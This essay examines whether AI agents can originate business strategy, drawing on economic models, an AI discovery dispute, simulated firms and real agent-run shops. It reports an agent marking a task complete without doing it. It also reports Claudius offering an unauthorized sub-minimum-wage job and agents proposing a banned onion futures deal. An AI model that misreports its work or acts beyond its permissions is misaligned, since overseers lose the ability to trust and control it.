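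Missing outcomes are easier to deal with. In Neshenko and Ryall's second setting, events can occur that were not on an agent's list. The agent adds each surprise to the list and adjusts its forecasting rules. The surprises eventually stop because only finitely many are possible, and the agents settle into a self-confirming equilibrium as before. An agent that had recorded only cabinet sales could learn that hospitals sometimes ask about monitoring. But its catalog of business models would stay the same, so it still could not choose to serve those customers.

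The third setting adds a manager who can put new business models into the catalog. Neshenko and Ryall first consider one who keeps searching until no new models are left to find, with a fixed chance of discovering one in each period. Each addition gives her agent something new to learn about, so one person can end the lock-in, at least for a while. The market settles again after the last addition.

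### Why managers may leave a profitable market alone

A real manager has to decide whether searching is worth the trouble. Neshenko and Ryall work out when it pays to search for a way of doing business that would save the firm s in every period. With the 0.9 discount factor, and with some of their terms combined, the manager should search only if

q × 0.9^d × (2w − 1) × 10s > K + q × (1 − 0.9^d) × V

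Here q is the chance that the search succeeds, d is the number of periods the market then takes to settle, and w is the chance that it settles without a price war. The firm therefore gains the saving with probability w and loses the same amount with probability 1 − w. K is the cost of the search and of any retaliation by competitors, and V is the value of carrying on as before.

Suppose q = 0.5, d = 2, w = 0.8, s = 2 and K = 1. The left side is then 4.86. If a firm earns 10 a period, V is 100 and the right side is 10.5, so its manager declines. If the firm earned only 2 a period, V would be 20 and the right side 2.9, and the same manager would go ahead. Managers therefore have less reason to disturb the agents' equilibrium when it is more profitable. Neshenko and Ryall expect patient firms with cheap capital to search more, and they expect much of the novelty to come from new entrants, which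 have no profitable position to protect.

The result depends heavily on the V term, which is there because the formula gives the firm no income from its existing business during the d periods after a discovery. That might describe an airline replacing its whole network, but the refrigeration company can keep selling cabinets while an engineer tries sensors in one pharmacy. Without the V term, even the rich firm's manager would search, since 4.86 is more than 1. Autonomous initiatives usually start small, next to the main business, so the argument applies least to the kind of initiative Burgelman studied.

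Another simplification has the opposite effect. Neshenko and Ryall describe a price war that brings profits close to zero, but their formula deducts only the lost saving. Deducting the full loss of profit would make managers of profitable firms more cautious than the formula implies.

### Can only people widen the frame?

Neshenko and Ryall assume that people can add to the frame and that present AI systems can't. This is partly a matter of definition, because they count everything the AI could assemble from its existing parts as already in the frame. Even if an agent created a new business that surprised everybody, the business would by their definition have been in the frame all along, so no experiment could show an AI system leaving its frame unaided. An experiment could still show how much of value the frame contains.

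Another part is a matter of permission. The frame in the model is the software that fixes what an agent may propose and what it measures, and it changes only when somebody updates it. The underlying language model usually has information about far more than the frame covers. An agent that sells cabinets runs on a language model trained on a great deal of text about hospitals, and the agent leaves hospitals out only because the firm's software has no price list or contract for them. If the firm let the agent write its own price lists, it would not need a person to add hospitals.

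Neshenko and Ryall also concede in a note that the person can be useful just by knowing about different things than the agent does, without any special mental powers. A second AI system with access to different information could presumably do the same job.

Their stronger claim is that people can sense that their picture of a situation is incomplete and go looking for the missing piece. A language model can write a list of things it may have overlooked, they argue, but writing the list doesn't change what it does next. They trace this to five gaps between people and current AI:

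- learning continually without forgetting
- learning from few examples
- coping with unfamiliar problems
- reasoning about causes
- setting one's own goals

Some of this evidence is already dated. The evidence that AI copes badly with unfamiliar problems includes a set of visual puzzles on which AI systems scored far below people in 2023. In July 2026, the ARC Prize Foundation's *Claude Opus 5* reported that the Anthropic model of that name scored 97.5 percent on the original version of the test. The evidence on goals holds up better, because when Kozachek and Srivastava left models among unsolved problems, most waited for an instruction. Neshenko and Ryall leave open whether the human advantage will last.

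An initiative from inside the frame can still be autonomous in Burgelman's sense. If the catalog includes hospitals while the official strategy is to sell to supermarkets, an agent that picks hospitals departs from the strategy but stays within its frame. This can't happen in the model, because the firm carries out whatever its agent recommends, and the only official strategy is the agent's latest choice.

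### Is predicting the same as having a theory?

Felin and Holweg (2024), in *Theory Is All You Need*, give a deeper reason to doubt that AI can originate a strategy. They argue that AI predicts from data, while people can reason from a theory about what causes what. A person can therefore believe something that the data don't yet support, and then run experiments to produce the missing data. Their example is heavier-than-air flight. By 1900 most attempts at powered flight had failed, and anyone forecasting from that record would have advised against trying. The Wright brothers thought they could solve the problem and built a wind tunnel to measure how wings behave.

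Felin adds a thought experiment in *Can AI Do Strategy?*, a debate by Chatterji, Csaszar and colleagues (2026). In it, a language model is trained on every scientific text written by 1633, when Galileo was on trial for teaching that the Earth goes around the sun. If asked about his theory, the model would call it wrong, because most of the texts did.

That is probably true, but it doesn't show that the model would lack the idea. By 1633 the texts included Copernicus's book of 1543 and Galileo's own *Dialogue* of 1632. A language model could have explained the theory that the Earth moves, and perhaps argued for it if asked, but it would have had little reason to favor it. The theory is therefore more like strategy B, which the agent gives too low a probability, than like the missing strategy C. Felin's objection is still serious, since a strategist has to decide which unpopular idea to back.

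Researchers at the University of Zurich have trained language models only on texts from before cutoff dates ranging from 1913 to 1946, so the thought experiment can now be tried. A fair version would draw many answers from each model and look for a single good one, because most educated people in 1633 would have failed Felin's test too.

Csaszar, a strategy professor at Michigan, replies in the same debate that people also learn only from the past. He thinks AI can go beyond its data by searching enormous numbers of combinations, having several agents challenge one another's plans, and combining language models with other kinds of predictive models. He notes that chess programs beat people by pairing a rough judgment of each position with a search through billions of moves.

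A chess program gets feedback on its moves within a few hours, but a firm may wait ten years for feedback on its strategy. Csaszar accepts this and thinks AI will learn strategy only if researchers find ways to measure good strategy, for example by testing how well a system forecasts the results of product launches.

Mathematics already has a reliable check, because others can verify a proof. In September 2026 OpenAI announced that its AI had solved a long-standing problem. In October it published 722 manuscripts from the same unreleased model. Many include proofs that a computer can check, but the announcement, *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, warns that the others could contain errors. Results like these strongly suggest that such systems can do more than repeat what they have read. But mathematicians had posed the long-standing problem and agreed in advance on what would count as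 a solution. By contrast, nobody had posed the problem of the vaccine fridges until the engineer saw a pharmacist checking them by hand.

The introduction to the journal issue that carried the debate, also called *Can AI Do Strategy?*, sorts strategic thinking into four levels:

1. Forecasting what will happen if current trends continue.
2. Estimating the effect of a familiar action.
3. Judging an action that is new to the firm by analogy with something similar elsewhere.
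4. Building a new account of cause and effect that makes some desired outcome possible.

Apple's move to design its own laptop chips, after it had done so for phones, is an example of level 3. At level 4, as the introduction describes it, people frame the problem, and AI recombines concepts and tests assumptions.

Felin and Holweg's argument applies mainly to level 4, which many autonomous initiatives don't require. The pharmacy service is a level 3 idea, because it takes something that works in supermarkets and tries it in hospitals. Language models are good at this kind of analogy, so even if Felin and Holweg are right about new theories, an AI agent could start initiatives that surprise the firm's top management.

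### Who discovered the enzyme system?

A dispute in September 2026 showed how hard it can be to establish who originated an idea. Anthropic announced that its model Claude had discovered a biological system in viruses that infect bacteria. The system includes a reverse transcriptase (an enzyme that copies RNA into DNA) next to repeating DNA that resembles part of the CRISPR gene-editing system.

According to Scripps News' *Anthropic's 'Claude-led' CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy*, Anthropic's biologists told Claude to search a huge database of DNA sequences for "interesting new examples" of reverse transcriptase. About 950 agents spent 21 hours on the search, picked out 3,500 enzymes and narrowed them to the 20 most promising. One agent then noticed a repeating pattern. Anthropic said its scientists had given "only high-level direction".

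A few days later Mario Rodríguez Mestre of the University of Copenhagen said he and his colleagues had been studying the same system for four years. They had not published, but they had used Claude for three years to write code and draft manuscripts. As The Irish Times reports in *Did Anthropic's artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026), Mestre worried that Anthropic had trained later versions of Claude on what his team told it. Anthropic replied that it had not trained Claude on any user transcripts and that its biology team had no access to them. After OpenAI's mathematics announcement, a leading mathematician likewise said he had been using the company's AI to work on the same problem.

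NDTV's *Did AI Discover A New Gene-Editing Tool?* finds no established evidence that Anthropic used Mestre's work. It reports that Anthropic acknowledges earlier research had identified the enzyme, but claims credit for connecting the enzyme with the pattern. Nobody has yet shown what the system does, and no peer-reviewed journal has published the work.

People chose the enzyme, the database and the goal of finding something interesting, and an agent picked out the pattern. By that account, the agent originated a finding, but the project was induced because the instructions called for this kind of search. Anthropic did not publish the exact prompts, so outsiders can't tell how strongly they steered the agent toward repeating patterns.

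Mestre's claim to have been first doesn't settle whether Claude found the pattern independently, because two groups that search the same public databases may well find the same thing. If his findings were in Claude's training data, however, the agent was recalling the pattern rather than discovering it. To find out, an investigator would need the prompts, the agents' logs and the training data, and only Anthropic has all three.

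A company would face the same difficulty on a smaller scale, because its employees discuss half-formed ideas with an AI system every day. If an agent later proposes one of those ideas, it may look new in the agent's log even though an engineer explained it in an earlier chat. The idea's origin hardly matters for the official strategy, because an autonomous initiative can begin with someone else's idea, but it matters a good deal to a manager deciding whether the firm still needs the engineer.

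### How good and how varied are AI-generated strategies?

According to Csaszar's essay, *Artificial Intelligence and Strategic Decision-Making* (Csaszar, Ketkar and Kim, 2024) found that experienced investors rated business plans generated by a language model more favorably, on average, than plans that entrepreneurs had submitted to a leading startup accelerator. However, the investors were judging documents, which language models are very good at writing. They also rated the plans before anyone had tried to sell anything.

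*Beyond Black Boxes* reports a randomized trial of a system designed around the theory-based view of strategy that Felin favors. The full version, called Aristotle, has ten AI assistants that help a manager state a problem, build a causal theory about it and plan experiments. The trial used a simpler version with three assistants. One proposes theories, another coaches the user, and a coordinator decides which of them answers.

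The researchers recruited managers online in December 2024 and kept 976 after excluding people who failed attention and consistency checks. Each manager watched a three-minute video on theory-based strategy and then wrote a plan for a profitable technology startup that would halve restaurant food waste within five years. One group then revised their plans without help, another could chat with OpenAI's GPT-4o while revising, and the third could chat with Aristotle, which also ran on GPT-4o. Two experts rated every plan from 1 to 5, before and after revision, without knowing which group it came from.

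The table compares each AI group's improvement with that of managers who had no help. An asterisk marks a difference that chance alone would produce less than 5 percent of the time.

| Managers | Quality, GPT-4o | Quality, Aristotle | Own estimate of success, GPT-4o | Own estimate of success, Aristotle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 976 | +0.26* | −0.03 | +1.7 points | +3.3 points* |
| 184 with ten or more years in management | +0.20 | +0.42* | +0.8 points | +4.0 points |
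| 113 with PhDs | +0.55 | +0.16 | +4.7 points* | +8.4 points* |

On average, ordinary GPT-4o improved the plans slightly, but Aristotle did not. Aristotle made managers more optimistic about their plans, especially managers with PhDs, nearly two-thirds of whom asked it only one question. Guiding people toward causal theories evidently doesn't guarantee that their theories will be better.

The paper emphasizes that experienced managers' plans improved with Aristotle and says this happened without inflated confidence, but its own figures don't support the claim about confidence. These managers' confidence in their theories rose by 0.39 on a seven-point scale compared with the unaided group, and this rise was statistically clearer than the gain in quality. The quality result only just passes the usual threshold, and the researchers compared several groups on many measures, so it needs to be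 replicated before anyone relies on it.

The researchers deliberately made the trial hard for Aristotle by using an easy problem, a cut-down system and online participants instead of senior executives. GPT-4o is also well behind the models of 2026. A newer model might do much better on the same task, but the researchers would still have chosen the problem, food waste.

When a firm is looking for a new direction, the quality of its best idea matters more than the average quality of its ideas. Suppose a firm collects twenty ideas and pursues only the best. If one source's ideas average 6 out of a possible 15 and typically vary by 1, the best of twenty will score about 7.9. If another source's ideas average only 5 but typically vary by 3, the best of twenty will score about 10.6. The firm should prefer the second source, even though most of its ideas are worse.

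AI may improve the average quality of solutions more than their variety. *Beyond Black Boxes* cites Boussioux and colleagues (2024), who found that collaborating with AI improved the quality of people's solutions but not their originality. Csaszar considers the related worry that firms using the same AI will have no advantage over one another, and answers that some will use it more imaginatively, as Amazon and Google did with the internet.

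Variety is also easy to overestimate. Neshenko and Ryall warn that many business models that look new only rearrange familiar parts and rest on the same idea about what makes money. An agent could give the refrigeration company fifty plans for leasing cabinets, renting them by the day or selling them with ten-year guarantees, and all of them might still assume that the company's customers are supermarkets.

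## What have AI agents started on their own when given a business to run?

Researchers have let AI agents run several businesses, most of them simulated and a few real. The agents get a goal, some money and some freedom over how to use it, so the records show what they started without being told to. The most detailed records come from *MiniCorp* (Zeng, Dai and colleagues, 2026), which simulates an online retailer staffed entirely by AI agents. The researchers built the simulation to study whether agents can run a company together, and to generate the kind of internal data that real firms keep private.

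### How MiniCorp works

The retailer sells phone chargers and similar products on a marketplace that resembles Amazon. A simulated shopper types a search, sees a page of results, and may click on a product and buy it. Rival sellers adjust their prices and advertising as their own sales change. Some of the simulator's economic rules come from a commercial business game and others from published research on real markets.

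Every agent runs on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and keeps one role throughout a run, such as chief executive, demand lead, supply lead or quality engineer. A role's definition covers only the business data the agent is responsible for and the kinds of decision it may propose. Zeng and colleagues leave everything else to the agents, including how they do the work, whom they write to and when they take a problem to the chief executive.

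Each simulated week follows the same cycle:

1. The simulator gives the agents the latest business data.
2. The agents analyze the data, message one another and propose decisions.
3. The chief executive agent accepts or rejects each proposal.
4. The simulator applies the accepted decisions and works out what happens in the following week.

The agents can propose only actions on a fixed list, such as changing a price, setting an advertising budget, ordering stock or switching suppliers. The simulator can't carry out anything else. An agent that thought hospitals would buy chargers in bulk could write to the chief executive about it, but nobody in the firm could act on the idea.

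### How much of the work the agents planned themselves

Each agent works through a queue of tasks, and the simulator records where each task came from. Of 30,248 tasks, 58 percent were left unfinished from the week before. Another 21 percent came from colleagues' messages, and 10 percent came from urgent messages that interrupted other work. Only 11 percent came from the agent's own plan for the week.

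The 11 percent probably understates how much the agents planned, because a task that an agent planned in week 3 and didn't finish counts as carried over in week 4. Agents planned 11 of the 42 new tasks themselves, or about 26 percent. Carried-over tasks may have had a different mix of origins from new ones, so the true share is uncertain.

Neither figure measures autonomous initiative in Burgelman's sense. Zeng and colleagues sort the tasks into six categories: restocking and logistics, quality problems, advertising and pricing, bookkeeping, customer service, and managing suppliers. A supply lead that decides to check the stock of charging cables has planned its own work, but a retailer's strategy already covers checking stock. Most self-planned tasks were therefore almost certainly induced. It also isn't clear whether 11 percent is low, because human employees plan a lot of their own routine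 work too, and Zeng and colleagues give no comparable count from a real firm.

### Advertising at a loss

A new product on a marketplace has a cold-start problem. The search engine ranks products partly by past clicks and sales, so a product that has never sold appears far down the results, where few shoppers see it. Advertising can bring in the first sales, but it usually loses money at the beginning.

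Zeng and colleagues ran the firm twice, for 26 weeks each time, from the same starting state and under the same market rules. In one run, they told the chief executive, advertising lead and finance lead to tolerate short-term advertising losses in order to learn about the market and later build up sales that didn't come from ads. They gave no such guidance in the other run.

| Over 26 weeks | With guidance | Without guidance |
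|---|---|---|
| Spending on advertising | about $1,700 | about $50 |
| Revenue | about $31,000 | under $200 |
| Gross profit before advertising | $3,645 | $43 |
| Gross profit after advertising | $1,913 | −$7 |

The profit figures leave out refunds, written-off stock and overheads, so even the guided firm may not have made money overall. It still did far better than the other firm, which barely sold anything.

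The guided firm's advertising was induced, because Zeng and colleagues had put it into the official strategy. The unguided firm's agents could have advertised just as much but chose not to. They behaved like the agents in Neshenko and Ryall's model, which never try a strategy that looks poor at first. In a separate test of the simulator, each extra dollar of advertising brought back only 53 cents during the period Zeng and colleagues observed, while the gain in unpaid sales grew slowly from 0.5 percent to 5.8 percent. An agent that judged advertising by its immediate return would have had a good reason to stop.

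A single pair of runs is weak evidence for the size of the effect. Zeng and colleagues also put the firm into ten difficult situations, such as a supplier shipping faulty units, and ran each one twice for eight weeks. In five of the ten, the firm took the action they were looking for in one run but not in the other. When rivals bid up the cost of advertising, for instance, the firm defended its advertising budget in one run and cut it in the other. Chance could therefore account for part of the gap between the guided and unguided firms, but the gap is so large that the guidance probably mattered.

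### Rewriting product titles

In week 11 of the guided run, the agent in charge of listings noticed that shoppers who typed certain searches were more likely to buy. One of these searches was "45w power adapter fast charge for pixel 9". The firm was selling a suitable product as "USB Wall Charger, Pixel 45W USB-C GaN Foldable Charger Block". The agent retitled it "USB Wall Charger, 45W Power Adapter Fast Charge for Pixel 9", and the new title went live in week 12. The charger rose in the search results, and its weekly sales went from 91 units to 189 at an unchanged price of $24.95.

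Zeng and colleagues did not prescribe this sequence of title changes in any prompt. The agent found a pattern in the data, decided how to respond and got the change made, which is initiative in the everyday sense.

It was still an induced initiative. The firm's business was selling chargers to people searching for them, and with the new title it sold more of the same charger to the same kind of customer. As with the regional manager's proposal for a shop in one more small town, the firm could approve the change without changing its strategy.

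Zeng and colleagues call the practice emergent, meaning that the roles did not specify it and that it was not simply a habit of the underlying model. The second condition is hard to check, because advice to put popular search terms in product titles is common online and GPT-5.6 Sol was probably trained on a good deal of it. Their definition is also looser than Mintzberg's, which requires a lasting pattern.

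At 189 units a week, the charger would bring in about $4,700 a week, and seven such weeks would exceed the guided firm's revenue for the whole 26 weeks. Sales therefore can't have stayed that high for long, unless the sales and revenue figures come from different runs. The reported rise also compares sales before and after the title change, and the firm's earlier advertising may still have been increasing sales afterward. The simulator can replay a week from a saved state, so a run with the old title would show how much of the rise was due to the new one.

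Some of what the agents did unprompted was not useful. The supply lead once found 19 out-of-stock products still on sale and asked the demand lead to pause them. The demand lead sent detailed replies full of data and marked the task complete without pausing any. The demand lead's behavior had no apparent objective, so it doesn't count as a project.

### Five other simulated businesses

Other simulated businesses give agents different amounts of freedom. *Can LLM Agents Be CFOs?* (Han, Qian and colleagues, 2026) makes the agent the finance chief of a consumer lending company with $15 million in cash. *MerchantBench* (Shi, Tao and colleagues, 2026) gives it an online shop that can offer 50 products at a time from a catalog of 98,843. *E-Commerce Bench* (2026) also uses online retail and adds bargaining with suppliers. In *CEO-Bench* (Chen, Narasimhan and Liu, 2026), the agent runs a startup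 that sells software subscriptions. *Vending-Bench* (2025), the earliest of the five, puts the agent in charge of a vending machine.

| Business | Goal that the researchers set | What the agent can do | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lending company, Han and colleagues | Survive 132 months, then be worth as much as possible | Each month, close the books, seek funding or pass | 16% of runs survived; both human experts did |
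| Online shop, Shi and colleagues | Highest net assets after a year | Use 26 tools to choose, list and price products | Best setup reached 27.3% of the human average |
| Online shop, *E-Commerce Bench* | Highest total assets after a year, plus six other measures | Use 18 tools, from market research to shipping | Best model multiplied its stake about 14 times; four models went bankrupt in some runs |
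| Software startup, Chen and colleagues | Most cash after 500 days | Use 34 tools, from pricing to research | Only three models ended above their starting $1 million |
| Vending machine, *Vending-Bench* | Run the machine over a long period | Order, stock and price products | Performance often got worse over time |

People set the goal in all five. According to *AutoVend* (2026), which introduces a larger vending simulation, benchmarks of this kind mainly score the money the agent ends up with. That score is a reasonable measure of business skill but a poor way to detect autonomous initiatives, because an agent that quietly abandoned its assigned market would score the same as one that stayed and made the same amount.

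The lending company leaves the agent the least room to start something on its own. The agent can take only one of three actions each month, so any initiative has to be about timing, such as when to raise money. It can't launch a new kind of loan or move into insurance.

### Agents that stop trying

Even with a clear goal and permission to act, many agents did very little. In Han and colleagues' lending company, GPT-5.4 looked around in the first month and then hardly acted again. It passed in 99.1 percent of months and ran out of cash in every run. A large version of Alibaba's Qwen3.5 kept requesting forecasts but never closed the books, and it put off raising money until the cash was nearly gone. Yet a much smaller version did best of the eleven models, surviving in 80 percent of its runs.

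Shi and colleagues describe a slower decline, which they call control-loop narrowing, in their online shop. An agent begins by looking for new products and adjusting prices. After some months it mostly reacts to supplier problems and rarely looks for products or changes prices unless an outside event prompts it. In one run, Kimi K2.6 decided on day 104 that the shop could not recover, although it could still take useful actions. It then did nothing in 355 of the remaining 523 periods in which it could act.

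Three people with no experience of online selling ran the same shop and ended with an average of about 218,000 yuan, compared with about 59,000 for the best combination of model and software. The sample is small, but the gap is wide. The three stayed active all year, trying more expensive products as they earned more and returning to cheap ones when the expensive ones did worse than they had hoped. Trying new products was part of the official strategy, because a shop that is supposed to maximize its assets should look for better ones.

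Some newer models are much more persistent. In the same shop, with the simpler of two software setups, GPT-5.6 Sol acted in at least 99.4 percent of its decision periods during every 30-day stretch, while the corresponding figure for Qwen3.7-Max was 11.1 percent. In Chen and colleagues' startup, Claude Fable 5 was still revising its strategy late in the run, whereas Claude Opus 4.8 explored widely at first and became passive once it had a cash reserve. How much initiative an agent shows therefore depends heavily on the model, as it did in the experiments with no task.

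An agent that keeps working is more likely to find something new, but it may just do more of the same. GPT-5.6 Sol made 7,257 tool calls, more than any other model, in pursuit of the goal Shi and colleagues set.

### Practices and theories the agents made up

Agents in the simulated shops invented ways of working. At its first opportunity in one run, GPT-5.6 Sol wrote a short program to set prices for 50 products. It set each price at 1.7 times the cost or the cost plus 6 yuan, whichever was higher, then rounded up to a price ending in 0.9. A product that costs 5 yuan would sell for 11.9, and one that costs 20 for 34.9. The fixed 6 yuan protects the margin on cheap products, where a percentage markup would bring in very little.

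Agents also wrote down their procedures for later use. Hermes, the more elaborate software setup in Shi and colleagues' study, periodically reviews what an agent has done and can turn it into written instructions, which it then revises. Agents produced such instructions in 17 of 24 runs. Because Hermes prompted the reviews, the agents acted less on their own initiative than MiniCorp's listing agent did when it changed its titles.

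Claude Opus 4.8 came up with something closer to a strategy. In one run it inferred that removing weak products would send more shoppers to the ones that remained, and it went from 47 products on day 54 to three on day 322. This might sometimes work in a real shop, but in the simulation demand for each product was independent of the others, so removing a product just lost its sales.

In Felin and Holweg's terms, Opus 4.8 had a theory but did not run the experiments to test it. It kept dated notes marking its hypotheses as validated or rejected, yet it held a false theory for most of a year. It could have checked the theory simply by removing five products for a month and seeing whether sales of the others rose.

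Both the pricing program and the shrinking shop were induced, because Shi and colleagues told the agents to maximize net assets. The agents decided what to sell and at what price, and Opus 4.8 made poor decisions.

In *CEO-Bench*, an agent running a startup can pay for market research and discover groups of customers it didn't know about. This seems to offer more room for a new direction, but Chen and colleagues put all 26 groups into the simulation beforehand, and the agent discovers them in the same order in any two runs with the same random settings. The agent can therefore enter only markets that the designers anticipated.

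### Project Vend

Real customers can suggest things that no designer thought of. In 2025 Anthropic and Andon Labs, a company that tests AI systems, let an agent they called Claudius run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. The shop was a refrigerator, some baskets and a tablet for paying. Claudius, which ran on Claude Sonnet 3.7, chose the stock and set the prices, while people from Andon Labs did the physical work.

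People set the goal here too. Anthropic instructed Claudius "to generate profits" by stocking popular products from wholesalers, according to the instructions Willison quotes in *Project Vend*. Anthropic also told Claudius it could go beyond snacks and drinks and try more unusual items.

Claudius made two notable changes to the business, and both ideas came from customers. An employee jokingly asked for a cube of tungsten, a very dense metal, and others followed. Claudius then developed a line of what it called "specialty metal items". Another employee suggested taking advance orders for special items, and Claudius announced a "Custom Concierge" service to do that.

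The shop lost money. Its steepest fall in value came when Claudius bought a large batch of the metal cubes and sold them at a loss, because it had quoted prices without looking up what the cubes cost. Claudius also missed some easy chances to make money. When a customer offered $100 for a six-pack of a Scottish soft drink that costs $15 online, Claudius replied that it would keep the request in mind.

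Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes a second phase with newer models, better tools and two new agents, one as chief executive and one to make custom merchandise. The shop largely stopped having weeks in which it lost money. Anthropic attributes much of the improvement to making Claudius follow procedures, such as checking costs and delivery times before quoting a price. Anthropic decided on the larger changes in direction, including the merchandise agent and new shops in New York and London, while Claudius chose the name of the business, "Vendings and Stuff".

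Claudius's most unusual venture in this phase again started with a customer. An engineer asked whether the shop would agree now on a price for a large quantity of onions in January. The chief executive agent approved and proposed 400 pounds at $0.65 a pound. The shop would pay the difference if the market price was higher in January, and the customer would pay it if the price was lower. If onions had cost $0.80 a pound, the shop would have owed $60. The chief executive agent also suggested the same arrangement for other goods. The plan ended when another employee pointed out that a 1958 law bans onion futures in the United States.

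Claudius had one idea that no customer proposed. After someone reported shoplifting, it tried to hire whoever reported it as a security guard for $10 an hour. The offer was below California's minimum wage, and Claudius had no authority to make it.

Anthropic suspects that many of the shop's problems came from training the model to be helpful, which made it act like a friend who wants to be nice. This may also explain where its initiatives came from. An agent that readily says yes to customers will take up their suggestions, including the good ones, but will have less reason to look for opportunities that nobody has suggested.

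### A shop and a café run by agents

Andon Labs later opened larger businesses. In April 2026 an agent called Luna was running Andon Market, a shop in San Francisco. KTVU's *New store managed by AI agents opens in San Francisco* reports that the owners gave Luna $100,000, a three-year lease and the goal of making a profit. Otherwise, according to Blooloop's *Andon Market*, they left it to "do whatever it wanted" with the space.

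Luna designed the shop, advertised jobs and interviewed applicants by phone. It hired two full-time workers, whom Andon Labs formally employs, according to Fortune (2026). It chose to sell household goods, games and books, including several about AI. It ordered too many candles, according to Bloomberg (2026), and made errors in the workers' schedules. Luna predicted a profit within three months, which the founders thought unlikely.

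The same month, Andon Labs opened a café in Stockholm, where an agent called Mona, running on Google's Gemini, manages human baristas. PYMNTS's *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed* reports that Mona read the lease, drew up a list of tasks and advertised jobs within days, then hired two baristas. It also made two unusual deals. A customer who wanted to give away coffee paid $952 for 300 codes, about $3.17 a cup, and a startup paid $317 to have a pastry named after it for three months.

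The café took in over $4,000 in its first fourteen days, but it is unclear whether it can cover its costs. UNB's *AI agent runs experimental Stockholm café as experts raise concerns* later reported that the café had made more than $5,700 in sales and had spent much of its starting budget of over $21,000, mostly on setup.

### Were any of these initiatives autonomous?

If the official strategy is simply to make a profit, every initiative in these shops was induced, including the onion contract. If the strategy is to sell food, drink and other goods to customers, a few initiatives fell outside it.

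| Initiative | Who suggested it | If the strategy is to sell goods |
|---|---|---|
| Metal cubes | A customer | Induced, since Anthropic had allowed unusual items |
| Taking orders in advance | A customer | Borderline: the same goods, sold in a new way |
| Onion price contract | A customer | Autonomous |
| Hiring a security guard | Claudius | Induced, since it protected the stock |
| Free-coffee codes | A customer | Induced |
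| Naming a pastry after a startup | Probably the startup | Autonomous |

The onion contract and the pastry deal are the best candidates for an autonomous initiative, even though customers probably thought of both. In the onion contract, the shop would have been betting on a commodity price, and in the pastry deal, the café was selling publicity. But employees stopped the onion contract before the shop signed anything, and the pastry deal, a single agreement for $317, was closer to a one-off sale than to a project. If Mona had gone on to sell the names of other pastries to other companies, the café would have had a small advertising business that nobody had planned.

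An experiment can show an agent departing from its strategy only if the strategy is narrow and the agent's permitted actions are broad. MiniCorp's agents have a fixed list of actions, so they can hardly depart from the strategy even if they have a good idea. Luna could do almost anything, but the owners' instructions were so broad that almost anything counted as following them. MiniCorp's researchers could get closer to these conditions by telling the firm that it sells only premium products, leaving cheap products available from its suppliers, and recording how often an agent proposes to sell the cheap ones anyway.

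People kept talking to the agents in the real shops, which gave those agents another advantage over the ones in the simulated shops and in Kozachek and Srivastava's experiment. Claudius had hundreds of messages from employees who wanted odd things. A message played a similar role inside MiniCorp, where six products had stayed off sale even though they were in stock. The demand lead had the data and the authority to put them back on sale but was busy with its own plan, and it acted only after the supply lead wrote to it. An agent may need someone else to point out an opportunity, even when it already has the information.

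### AI laboratories as firms

AI developers also use AI to run part of their main business, research. They spend far more on it than anyone spends on a café, and they have published measures of how much of the work their agents do.

In September 2026, Anthropic reported in a post on measuring the pace of AI development that Claude "led" 26 percent of the company's AI research and development in August, up from under 1 percent in February. "Led" refers to what Anthropic calls AL4 work, which Claude leads under human supervision. Anthropic's own models rated the work, so the figure depends on how well they judge who was leading.

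Leading a project is different from starting one. Suppose a laboratory asks Claude to halve the memory a new model needs. Claude might design the experiments, assign parts of the work to other agents, drop an approach that isn't working and write up the results. By ordinary standards it would have led the project, but the project would be induced, because people asked for it.

OpenAI is more explicit about the division of labor between people and AI. In "Research acceleration", from September 2026, it announced that it had built an "automated research intern", which it defines as a system that works under human direction on well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. It says that "people still set our research priorities". Help Net Security reported that people had to intervene in more than half of the successful tasks lasting four to eight hours.

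An OpenAI agent that does such a task well is doing induced work, because somebody has already defined the task. But some tasks leave a lot of room for initiative. If the refrigeration company asked an agent to find out why sensors fail, the agent might find that they fail more often in pharmacies and suggest a new product for pharmacies. Research tends to produce side results like this, so a laboratory might be a better place than a vending machine to look for autonomous initiatives.

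A rise in Anthropic's percentage wouldn't show that this was happening. Both companies want to automate AI research, so an agent that takes over more of it is carrying out the official strategy. A more informative measure would be how many lines of research agents proposed outside the laboratory's plan, how many went ahead, and how many were still running a year later.

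## Do agents trained to stay within instructions have room for initiative?

An agent in an AI laboratory might find a promising line of research outside the plan and have the time and tools to pursue it. Whether it does depends partly on its training, because OpenAI and Anthropic both want their models to stay within what people have asked for and allowed. But an agent can depart from the official strategy without exceeding its permissions, so this training need not rule out autonomous initiatives.

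### Outside the strategy or outside the permissions

Actions fall into three classes, depending on whether they fit the strategy and whether the agent has permission for them:

- An induced action falls within the official strategy. The refrigeration company's agent reorders sensors for supermarket cabinets.
- An authorized departure falls outside the strategy, but the agent uses only permissions it already has. An agent that may lend spare sensors to any possible customer lends three to a hospital pharmacy.
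- An unauthorized action goes beyond the agent's permissions. The agent signs a two-year contract with the hospital, although only the sales director may sign contracts.

Most of the initiatives Burgelman studied probably fell outside corporate strategy but were authorized. Gamma Corporation's strategy did not include medical equipment, but the company had given its medical equipment venture a manager, a budget and a place in a division.

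The earliest work on a venture is harder to classify as authorized or unauthorized. Usually nobody has permitted or forbidden a champion to use slack time in the workshop, and employees tend to assume that they may do what isn't forbidden. An agent trained to assume the opposite would treat much of what a human champion does in the first months as unauthorized.

### The engineer who defied David Packard

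Some celebrated initiatives were clearly unauthorized. David Packard, a co-founder of Hewlett-Packard, describes one in his 1995 memoir, *The HP Way*. Chuck House, an engineer at the company's oscilloscope laboratory in Colorado Springs, was developing a display monitor, and his superiors advised him to abandon it. He went on vacation to California and showed a prototype to possible customers on the way. When he got back, he found that Packard also wanted the project stopped.

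House carried on because customers had liked the monitor, and he persuaded his research manager to rush it into production. HP sold more than 17,000 of them for about $35 million. Packard later gave House a medal for "extraordinary contempt and defiance beyond the normal call of engineering duty."

In a popular retelling, Packard said he didn't want to see the monitor in the laboratory on his next visit, and House obeyed literally by moving it to the factory.

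The organizational scholar Babis Mainemelis calls this creative deviance. *Stealing Fire* (2010) defines it as an employee continuing to work on a new idea after a manager has ordered them to stop. Bootlegging doesn't require such an order, since a bootlegger may never have asked for permission. Mainemelis expects creative deviance where a company urges everyone to have ideas but can pay to develop only a few, and where managers don't enforce their orders consistently. HP seems to fit, since House's own research manager helped him.

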